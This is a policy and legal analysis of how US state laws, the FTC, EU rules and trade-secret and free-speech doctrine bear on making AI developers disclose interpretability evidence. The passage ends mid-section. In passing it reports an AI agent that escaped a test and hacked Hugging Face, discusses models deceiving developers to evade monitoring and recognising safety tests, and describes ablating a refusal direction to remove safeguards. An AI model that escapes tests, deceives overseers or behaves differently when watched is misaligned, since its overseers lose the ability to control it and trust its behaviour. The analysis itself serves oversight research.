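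The outcome will affect how much interpretability evidence the Commission can obtain. The exemption should not protect test records for a released model, because Article 53 expressly requires developers to document testing. But if Scannell is right, a company could use a model it never releases in its own research for months, and the AI Office could not demand to examine the model or see what the company's researchers had learned about its internals.

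## What US law makes frontier developers disclose

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the largest AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. None of these laws mentions interpretability, and none gives a state agency the access to weights and activations that the European Commission has under the AI Act. Congress has not passed a similar law. The main federal tool is the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which it used in 2026 to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI.

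### Large models and large companies

The three laws share most of their definitions. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. At six operations per parameter and token, a model with 500 billion parameters and 34 trillion training tokens would take

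6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.4 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations

and would just qualify.

Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised billions but had little revenue would have to provide only a basic report on each model and reports of serious incidents.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

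### What developers publish and report

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects its weights. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The text of the law that AGORA reproduces does not prescribe a method for these assessments, so a developer can rely entirely on behavioural evidence.

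New York's law, the RAISE Act, originally differed more from California's. Amendments that the governor signed in March 2026 brought the two into line, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes as closely mirroring California's law. The main differences are these:

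| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Framework | Describes the developer's approach | Describes "in detail" what the developer does | Describes the developer's approach |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
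| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Although the states receive only this summary, their laws may reach further here than the AI Act, whose research exemption could prevent the AI Office from overseeing models that a developer never releases.

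One type of reportable incident involves deception by a model, which interpretability researchers study. The model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. In California, the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors activations for signs of deception might have more to report than one that doesn't.

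The other types of incident all require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. Amendments to SB 53 limited some of them to cases where harm actually occurs, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. When an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, California law would probably have required OpenAI to report the incident only if the agent had deceived the company in the way the statute describes.

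### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, requires a large developer to hire an independent firm every year from 2028 to check whether it has complied with the state's rules on frameworks and transparency reports. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. This partly addresses a complaint from John Curran, the Senate Republican leader. WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reported that he said nothing in an earlier draft would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor.

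The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of whatever it published. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and take no copies. It then publishes a redacted version of the auditor's report, and the state receives the same version. A firm that the developer chose and paid may therefore be the only outsider that sees the full evidence.

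METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls this a procedural audit because it checks whether the developer followed the required processes, not whether its models are safe. It is therefore hard to argue that an auditor needs white-box access. An auditor doesn't have to look at activations to confirm that a developer assessed the risk of a cyberattack and published a summary. In its comparison of these laws with the EU rules, METR mentions activations only when discussing the EU's Code of Practice.

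### Promises that become duties

A developer can still bind itself to do interpretability work, because all three laws require it to follow its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model's activations for signs that the model recognises safety tests. If it released a model without running the test, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. In Illinois, the auditor would have to check whether the developer ran the test and could reasonably ask for the records.

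This duty lasts only while the promise stays in the developer's framework, and the developer can delete the test if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A developer that never mentions its model's internals has no such duty, so a cautious lawyer might advise against making the promise.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and allows it to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would improve safety and transparency. The office could plausibly use this power to make developers report any interpretability tests they had run. It would be much harder to read the power as allowing the office to order new experiments.

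### False or misleading claims

The three laws also regulate what developers choose to say. A frontier developer may not make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. Statements are exempt only if they were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest but careless claim could still break the law.

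Suppose a large developer announces that it searched its model's internals and found no sign that the model intended to escape human control. If its researchers had found such signs, the statement would be false. If they had found none, but their method had detected only 4 of 20 similar problems planted as a test, the statement would be true but arguably misleading. A developer that knew this result would struggle to show that its announcement was reasonable. One that had never tested its method might have a better defence, which would give developers a reason not to test.

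The attorney general would first have to learn what the researchers knew, most likely from an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report violations to the authorities. Developers must also keep unredacted copies of published documents for five years. In Illinois, an auditor might also notice that the records do not support a published claim.

The LessWrong discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the objection that the law's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid discussing that risk. This is a serious problem for interpretability in particular, because a large developer must summarise its risk assessments but can usually decide whether to publish research on its model's activations. It may face a penalty for overstating uncertain findings if it publishes, but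 it usually faces none for withholding them.

However, omitting a finding can make another statement misleading. Suppose a transparency report concludes from behavioural tests that a model is safe, while an unpublished study found that the model recognised those tests. Leaving out the study would give readers a false picture of the evidence. The ban on misleading statements therefore gives developers some reason to disclose bad findings they already have, but also some reason not to start studying their models' internals if they haven't already.

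The penalties are probably too small to have much effect either way. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would pay at most 0.2% of it for a first violation, whereas the AI Act's maximum fine is at least 3%. According to the Assembly committee, SB 53's penalty was originally up to $10 million. The penalties apply only to large developers, even though the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller ones. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

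### Disclosure without verification

Supporters of these laws argue that a government cannot write good rules for a technology it knows little about. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Bailey also argues that such laws hold developers to their safety commitments.

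Critics reply that a disclosure nobody checks may be worth little. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind their capabilities, and calls for public, standardised testing tools. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement too, but it was dropped during negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In Illinois, the technology trade group TechNet objected to what the audit rule would require of private auditors, though OpenAI endorsed the bill.

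The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. The comparison supports the critics more than it supports California's or New York's law, because listed companies in the US must also have their accounts audited, and investors can sue over misleading statements. California and New York don't require audits of AI developers, and none of the three states lets members of the public sue under these laws over a false statement.

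*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California is implementing SB 53, takes a position between the two sides. It describes a bargain in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. "Verify" seems too strong a word for a law that requires no audit and gives the government no power to inspect a model. The report itself concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Its contributors know the subject well, though since working on it one has joined the California office that receives incident reports, one has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

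There is still little public evidence of how well SB 53 works. The state does not have to start publishing its yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports until January 2027.

Unverified disclosure seems useful when an ordinary employee would know that a statement was false. If a developer claims that an outside firm tested its model, many people at both companies know whether that is true. Unverified disclosure is much less useful for claims about a model's internals, because only a few specialists could tell a careful search of those internals from a superficial one, and outsiders could not repeat either search without the model's weights.

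### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a 1983 policy, the FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh that injury. Neither test has a threshold for computing power or revenue, and neither is limited to catastrophes. A developer that falsely advertised its model as free of racial bias could therefore break federal law without breaking SB 53.

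In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month, Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Neither article mentions interpretability research.

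The FTC could almost certainly obtain interpretability research if it already existed and was relevant. The agency can demand documents, written answers and testimony under oath, which could bring out findings that nobody had written down. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts have generally enforced such demands when the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. A memo showing that a model recognised its safety tests would easily be relevant if the developer had used those tests to sell the model.

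These powers are much less useful when the research has not been done, because they probably cannot make a company run a new experiment. The European Commission's requests for information under the AI Act probably have the same limit.

The FTC has a less direct way to make companies create evidence. It expects them to have a reasonable basis for a factual advertising claim before they make it. A developer that wanted to advertise its model as having no hidden objectives would first need evidence that it has none. No current method can show this, so the developer would have to weaken the claim or drop it.

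If the FTC found that a developer had violated the law, a settlement could conceivably require regular tests of a model's internals. The FTC's privacy settlements have often required independent assessments for up to 20 years. Like Massachusetts' settlement with the lender Earnest, this requirement would bind only one company, and only if that company agreed to it or lost in court.

### Proposals in Congress

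Some senators want to give the FTC a more specific law to enforce. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and the Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford announced a bill on 24 September 2026 to set disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Under such a law, the FTC would not have to show that a missing disclosure had misled consumers. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

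Other proposals would collect different information or change who checks developers. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) reported in July that the industry and the Trump administration might agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). An independent standard-setter could eventually write a common interpretability test, and the state laws provide no clear way to create one.

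### Pre-emption

Congress can also pre-empt state laws, or override them with a federal one. Two attempts to pre-empt state AI laws had failed by April 2026 (Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). President Trump promised a federal standard in a December 2025 executive order, and the White House published a framework for one in March 2026. Neither document can override a state statute by itself, so the administration still needs Congress to pass a law.

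The most developed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that it would create federal requirements for frontier models. It would also suspend state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In December, Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) noted that nobody had formally introduced it yet.

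The three existing state laws are so similar that Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* calls them a national standard in effect. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. This similarity weakens the usual argument for pre-emption, which is that companies should not have to follow fifty different laws. Londono (2026) makes that argument in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a comment on a framework by Senator Maria Cantwell, saying that a federal statute would help only if it replaced the state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. The argument will become stronger if the state laws diverge.

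California may soon change its law on frontier AI. On 7 December, legislators there introduced several bills, including proposals for independent oversight of developers. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports one of them, AB 1, saying it would bring SB 53 closer to what that law should have been. Another, SB 27, would limit the computing power that developers use for AI research and delay their use of new models in that research.

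The June draft could conflict with some of these bills. It would probably also suspend much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, although state rules on automated decisions, which regulate how companies use AI, might survive. None of the three laws explicitly requires developers to produce interpretability evidence, so suspending them would not remove such a requirement. But Illinois could lose its audit requirement before the first audit took place, and New York could lose its power to ask for more information.

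## Trade secrets, compelled speech and other legal limits

If a legislature required interpretability evidence, developers could object that the law exposed their trade secrets, forced them to speak, made their models easier to steal or demanded the impossible. Most of these objections are stronger against a duty to publish the evidence than against a duty to show it to a regulator in confidence.

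### Trade secrets in the EU

The weights of a closed model are almost certainly a trade secret, but interpretability evidence is harder to classify. A detailed map of a model's features might help a competitor work out how the developer trained it. A finding that the model recognised its safety tests would help a competitor much less, and the developer might want to hide it mainly because it is embarrassing. Under the preamble to the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, however, information can have commercial value if its release would harm the holder's business interests, so the developer could at least argue that the finding is a trade secret.

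Winning that argument would give the developer little protection against a law requiring disclosure. The directive protects companies from theft and misuse of their secrets, but Article 1(2) leaves in place any EU or national rule that requires them to disclose secrets to the public or to authorities in the public interest. Article 5 also protects people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing, if they act in the general public interest. An employee who leaked the finding about safety tests would have a good defence if the developer had told the AI Office the opposite.

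Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to keep the trade secrets they obtain confidential, expressly including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must protect the data and delete them when they are no longer needed. A developer therefore cannot refuse a request just by calling its weights secret. Under the GDPR, too, an authority or court, not the company, decides how much the company may withhold as secret.

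A developer might still worry that its evidence will be released later, because people in the EU can request documents that EU bodies hold. In *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* (2020), the CJEU let the European Medicines Agency release a clinical study report that a drug company had submitted to get a medicine approved. The Court refused to presume that such reports are confidential, so the company had to show specifically how the release would harm it. In competition cases, however, the courts presume that the Commission's investigation files are confidential, and the Commission would probably ask for the same treatment of its files on AI models.

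### Monsanto's pesticide data

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this can protect trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to register its pesticides, and objected when a new statute let the agency disclose some of the data and use them to assess competitors' products. The outcome depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed the data over:

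| Date of submission | Promise in the law at that time | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | None | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1978 | Limited protection, with the limits set out in advance | No |

From 1978, Monsanto knew the conditions and accepted them in exchange for permission to sell its products. A new law on interpretability evidence could likewise state in advance what developers must hand over and who will see it.

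Developers can reasonably reply that nobody in the US needs a licence to release a language model, so the government gives them nothing in exchange for disclosure. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to extend *Monsanto* to raisin growers, because selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government grants. No court has decided whether releasing a frontier model should be treated like selling pesticides, as in *Monsanto*, or like selling raisins, as in *Horne*.

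*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is the best authority for developers who object to publication. A Massachusetts law required cigarette makers to report each brand's ingredients to the state, which could publish the lists if that might improve public health. A federal appeals court struck the law down as a taking because publication would have destroyed the value of the recipes. A regulator who reads a secret in confidence leaves most of that value intact, so a taking is much harder to prove. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets without legal authority, and exempts confidential commercial information from freedom of information requests.

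Even a successful claim might only win the developer money. In *Monsanto*, the Court declined to block the statute because the company could sue for compensation. But the leading AI developers' secrets are so valuable that the prospect of compensating them could deter a legislature from requiring publication.

### Source code in trade agreements

Several trade agreements stop governments from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of doing business.

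| Agreement | What the ban covers | Exception most relevant to regulators |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact (2018) | Source code of mass-market software | A government may require changes to the code so that it complies with the law |
| US, Mexico and Canada (2020) | Source code, and algorithms expressed in it | A regulator may demand access for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action |
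| EU and UK (2021) | Source code | Courts, competition authorities and regulators that protect the safety of users online may demand access |

The last two agreements require safeguards against unauthorised disclosure when a regulator demands the code, so confidential access fits their exceptions much better than publication does.

These clauses probably do not cover interpretability evidence, because programmers do not write weights or activations as they write source code. A developer could argue that the weights amount to an algorithm, but the agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada protects only algorithms "expressed in" source code. The clauses would matter more if a regulator also wanted the code that runs or trains the model. An investigation into one incident would then easily fit that agreement's exception, but a rule that every developer must submit its code before release might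 not. Only governments can enforce these agreements, and the North American one does not bind the European Commission.

### The METR assessment

When evidence is confidential, everyone else has to rely on the people who have seen it. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR chose its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR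 could tell readers where a redaction affected its conclusions, but could not show them the redacted evidence.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published analysis put the speedup at 1.9 times, but other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa writes that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A year's worth of progress at the old rate would take about eleven months at the low end of that range and about four at the high end. METR had additional evidence, unavailable to its readers, to help it choose within the range. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the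 acceleration will continue.

Confidential access also let METR make a comparison that it could not have made from the public report alone. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR had, the central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

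Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment in November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, while accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from a committee. This is a good argument, because Anthropic's stated concern is that other developers would learn from the material, which would not happen if the committee kept the document confidential. The company might doubt that the committee would do so.

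The evidence in this case was about the pace of research, not any model's internals, but an interpretability review could easily end the same way. Outsiders would hear that experts had searched a model for signs of deception and found none, but not which features the experts had examined or how many planted problems the same method had missed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, some weeks before the assessment came out. The objection is particularly serious for interpretability, where researchers often find each other's mistakes by repeating an experiment.

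Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, so it alone could decide what to redact. A statute could give that decision to a regulator, who might have allowed fewer redactions in this case.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and it protects companies too. Courts apply one of three tests to a compelled disclosure. Under strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for commercial speech, requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

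The compelled-speech test that is easiest for a state to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Ohio, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure. Under the test, a state can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome.

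In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that part of a California transparency law probably violated the First Amendment. It required large social media companies to report to the state how they defined and moderated categories of content such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that these reports were not commercial speech, because they made companies take positions on politically disputed categories that the state had chosen, so it applied strict scrutiny. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

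### The challenge to AB 2013

The same appeals court is now considering California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law applies to developers of any size and covers models released since January 2022.

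xAI sued to block the law. It argues that AB 2013 compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. In its view, even a partial list of sources could show competitors which data to collect. California replies that the summaries are ordinary facts about a product and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, called the law modest on its face but thought the constitutional arguments worth following.

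On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. In the order, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he reasoned that the summaries help people decide whether to use xAI's model or another one, so they are likely to be commercial speech. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, when Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and developers must comply with the law in the meantime. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so it may not settle the constitutional questions.

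The case could still affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could nullify transparency laws already in force. Lawfare also expects the choice of legal test to matter well beyond AB 2013. The Knight First Amendment Institute sides with California on the speech claim, although it exists to defend free speech. Its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

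### Contested readings of a model

A developer can usually state where its training data came from without interpreting anything, but interpretability evidence mixes facts with inferences. Suppose a developer trains a probe on a model's activations, and the probe separates safety tests from ordinary requests 94% of the time. That percentage is a fact, but the claim that the model "recognises" tests is an inference, since the probe may be detecting only that tests are longer. The claim that the model behaves better because it recognises tests is a further inference that other experiments would have to test.

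In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit considered California's required cancer warning for glyphosate, a weedkiller that one international agency had classified as probably carcinogenic. Other regulators, including the US Environmental Protection Agency, disagreed. The court held that the warning was not purely factual and uncontroversial, even in a version that mentioned the disagreement. A law that made developers label their models "deceptive" based on a disputed interpretation of the models' activations would probably fail for the same reason.

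A duty to report the probe's accuracy and how the developer measured it is much more likely to be upheld. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the same court let a city require phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in certain ways might exceed federal limits on radiation exposure. The statement was accurate, although people disagree about whether phones are dangerous. If a developer could describe its own experiment, it would also find it harder to object that the state had chosen its words.

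Confidentiality does less to answer compelled-speech objections than trade-secret objections. A California law required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and to give the assessments to the state on request. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this compelled speech even though the public would not see the assessments. Giving regulators a power to access models avoids most of this problem, because a regulator who records a model's activations does not make the developer say anything. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, would apply instead. Under *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a business must normally have an opportunity for neutral review before the government punishes it for refusing an inspection.

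European developers have no equally strong objection to compelled speech. The closest is the narrower rule in *Orkem*, which bars the Commission from forcing a company to give answers that admit an infringement. The Commission could demand the probe's results but probably could not make the developer write that its risk assessment had been inadequate.

### Stolen weights and exposed safeguards

A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief could run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer could not withdraw the stolen copy. Every organisation that receives the weights is another place from which someone could steal them.

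Attackers have targeted evaluators. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

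This is a strong argument against sending copies of weights to regulators, but not against letting regulators examine them. Experts can work on the developer's machines, and the EU's 2026 implementing regulation allows access to the hosting infrastructure. Such access still adds people and accounts that an attacker could exploit, but the developer already manages that risk for its own researchers.

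Published findings can also be dangerous. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues removed one pattern from the activations of openly released models, which then mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Publishing such a finding about a developer's own model would add little risk, because outsiders could not use it without the weights, and if the weights were public they could find the pattern themselves. Publishing the details of a probe that monitors users' conversations would be riskier, because people could practise wording their requests to avoid it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it lets evaluators see information that it won't publish because the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

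### Demanding what nobody can do

If a law required developers to explain why a model produced any given output, based on the model's internals, no developer could comply using current methods. The law would in effect ban large language models, and a court would probably assess it as a ban.

In the EU, a measure must be proportionate, meaning that it suits its aim, goes no further than necessary and does not impose excessive burdens. Courts give the legislature wide discretion on technical subjects. In *Fedesa* (1990), drug companies challenged a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming, arguing that there was no scientific evidence of harm. The Court of Justice upheld the ban because it would overturn such measures only if they were manifestly inappropriate. Scientific uncertainty alone would therefore not defeat an interpretability requirement. A challenger would have a better chance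 arguing that the required evidence is too unreliable to serve the law's aim, which would make the requirement unsuitable.

American developers would more likely complain about a lack of fair notice. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside penalties against broadcasters because the regulator had not warned them that brief swearing or nudity could break its rules. A duty to provide "an adequate explanation of the model's internal reasoning" would have a similar defect. Experts might disagree about whether a probe is enough or an attribution graph is needed, and the developer could not know in advance which the regulator wanted.

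A law can be clear but impossible to obey. California required new models of semi-automatic pistol to stamp identifying marks on each cartridge they fired, and manufacturers sued, arguing that no one could do this reliably. In *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. State of California* (2018), the state's Supreme Court held that impossibility might excuse a breach in some cases but did not allow courts to strike down the statute. Manufacturers responded to the requirement by not introducing new models, so no new semi-automatic pistol joined the state's approved list for about ten years after the rule took effect in 2013. Older models without the feature stayed on sale. An impossible interpretability rule that exempted existing AI models could similarly keep old models in use and shut out safer replacements.

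Legislatures sometimes deliberately set targets that look impossible. In 1970 Congress ordered car makers to cut certain emissions by 90% within about five years, before they had the technology. The deadlines slipped, but catalytic converters arrived in 1975. Supporters of an interpretability requirement could argue that AI developers, too, will invest in the research only if they have to. But exhaust emissions were measurable, and researchers have no comparable way to measure whether they have understood a model. Cotra similarly writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring the wider risk of losing control of AI.

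The objection is weak against a duty to run a specified test and report the result with its error rate. Developers can already train probes, and they can comply even if a probe finds nothing or its result can't be interpreted.

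## Ways to write an interpretability requirement

A legislature that wanted interpretability evidence could require developers to report their interpretability work, to use interpretability methods or justify not using them, to have those methods tested to see whether they find known flaws, or to let outside examiners study their models. A law could combine these duties, and a developer could try to game each of them.

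| Duty | What the developer must do | Who checks | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Publish which internal methods it used before release and what they found | The public, or a regulator that can punish false statements | Run several analyses and publish the most comforting |
| Use or justify | Examine the model's internals or explain in writing why not | A regulator able to judge the reasons | Run a token test, or reuse last year's excuse |
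| Known-answer test | Show that its method finds flaws that someone else planted | The body that planted them | Tune the method to the flaws it expects |
| White-box access | Let outsiders examine the model | The examiners | Choose lenient examiners, or give them slow or partial access |

### Reporting what the developer did

A reporting duty is the easiest to write. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported one in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). It would make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that companies could learn from each other and outsiders could see which were more careful. Amodei hoped interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably finds a wide range of problems, but he opposed requiring companies to run such scans yet because it was unclear what a law should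 make them do.

Anthropic has a stake in this, since Amodei also wrote that the company would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. A disclosure rule would draw attention to its research. A rule forcing competitors to do the same research might have benefited Anthropic even more, but Amodei argued against one.

The value of a report depends on what the law requires it to contain. *Transparent AI* (2025) observes that most regulatory documents do not specify how to evaluate explainability or report the results. A developer that only had to "describe its use of interpretability" could comply by writing a paragraph about a research paper. The law could instead require each method's purpose, the version of the model it examined, the result, and how often the method had found flaws planted to test it.

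The law could require developers to register each analysis before running it, to stop them from running ten and publishing only one. US law has required companies to register many drug trials publicly since 2007, which makes unfavourable results harder to hide. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes another check, in which an independent evaluator publishes a review of the developer's evaluations and risk reports.

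### Using the methods or giving a good reason

British listed companies must follow a corporate governance code or tell shareholders why they depart from it, a rule known as "comply or explain." An AI law could similarly require developers to provide interpretability evidence or explain why they left it out, perhaps as part of a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could eventually demand a safety case before a large training run, as they do before someone builds a nuclear power plant.

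The requirement's effect would depend heavily on which excuses the regulator accepted. The regulator should not accept "interpretability is immature" on its own, because that applies to every model. A developer would have a better excuse if it had trained a probe to detect deception, and the probe had flagged 11 of 20 deceptive copies of the model and 9 of 20 honest ones. That is barely better than guessing, so the developer could reasonably rely on other tests. But to give this excuse, the developer would have had to try the method and measure its reliability, which is most of what the legislature wanted.

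### A test with known answers

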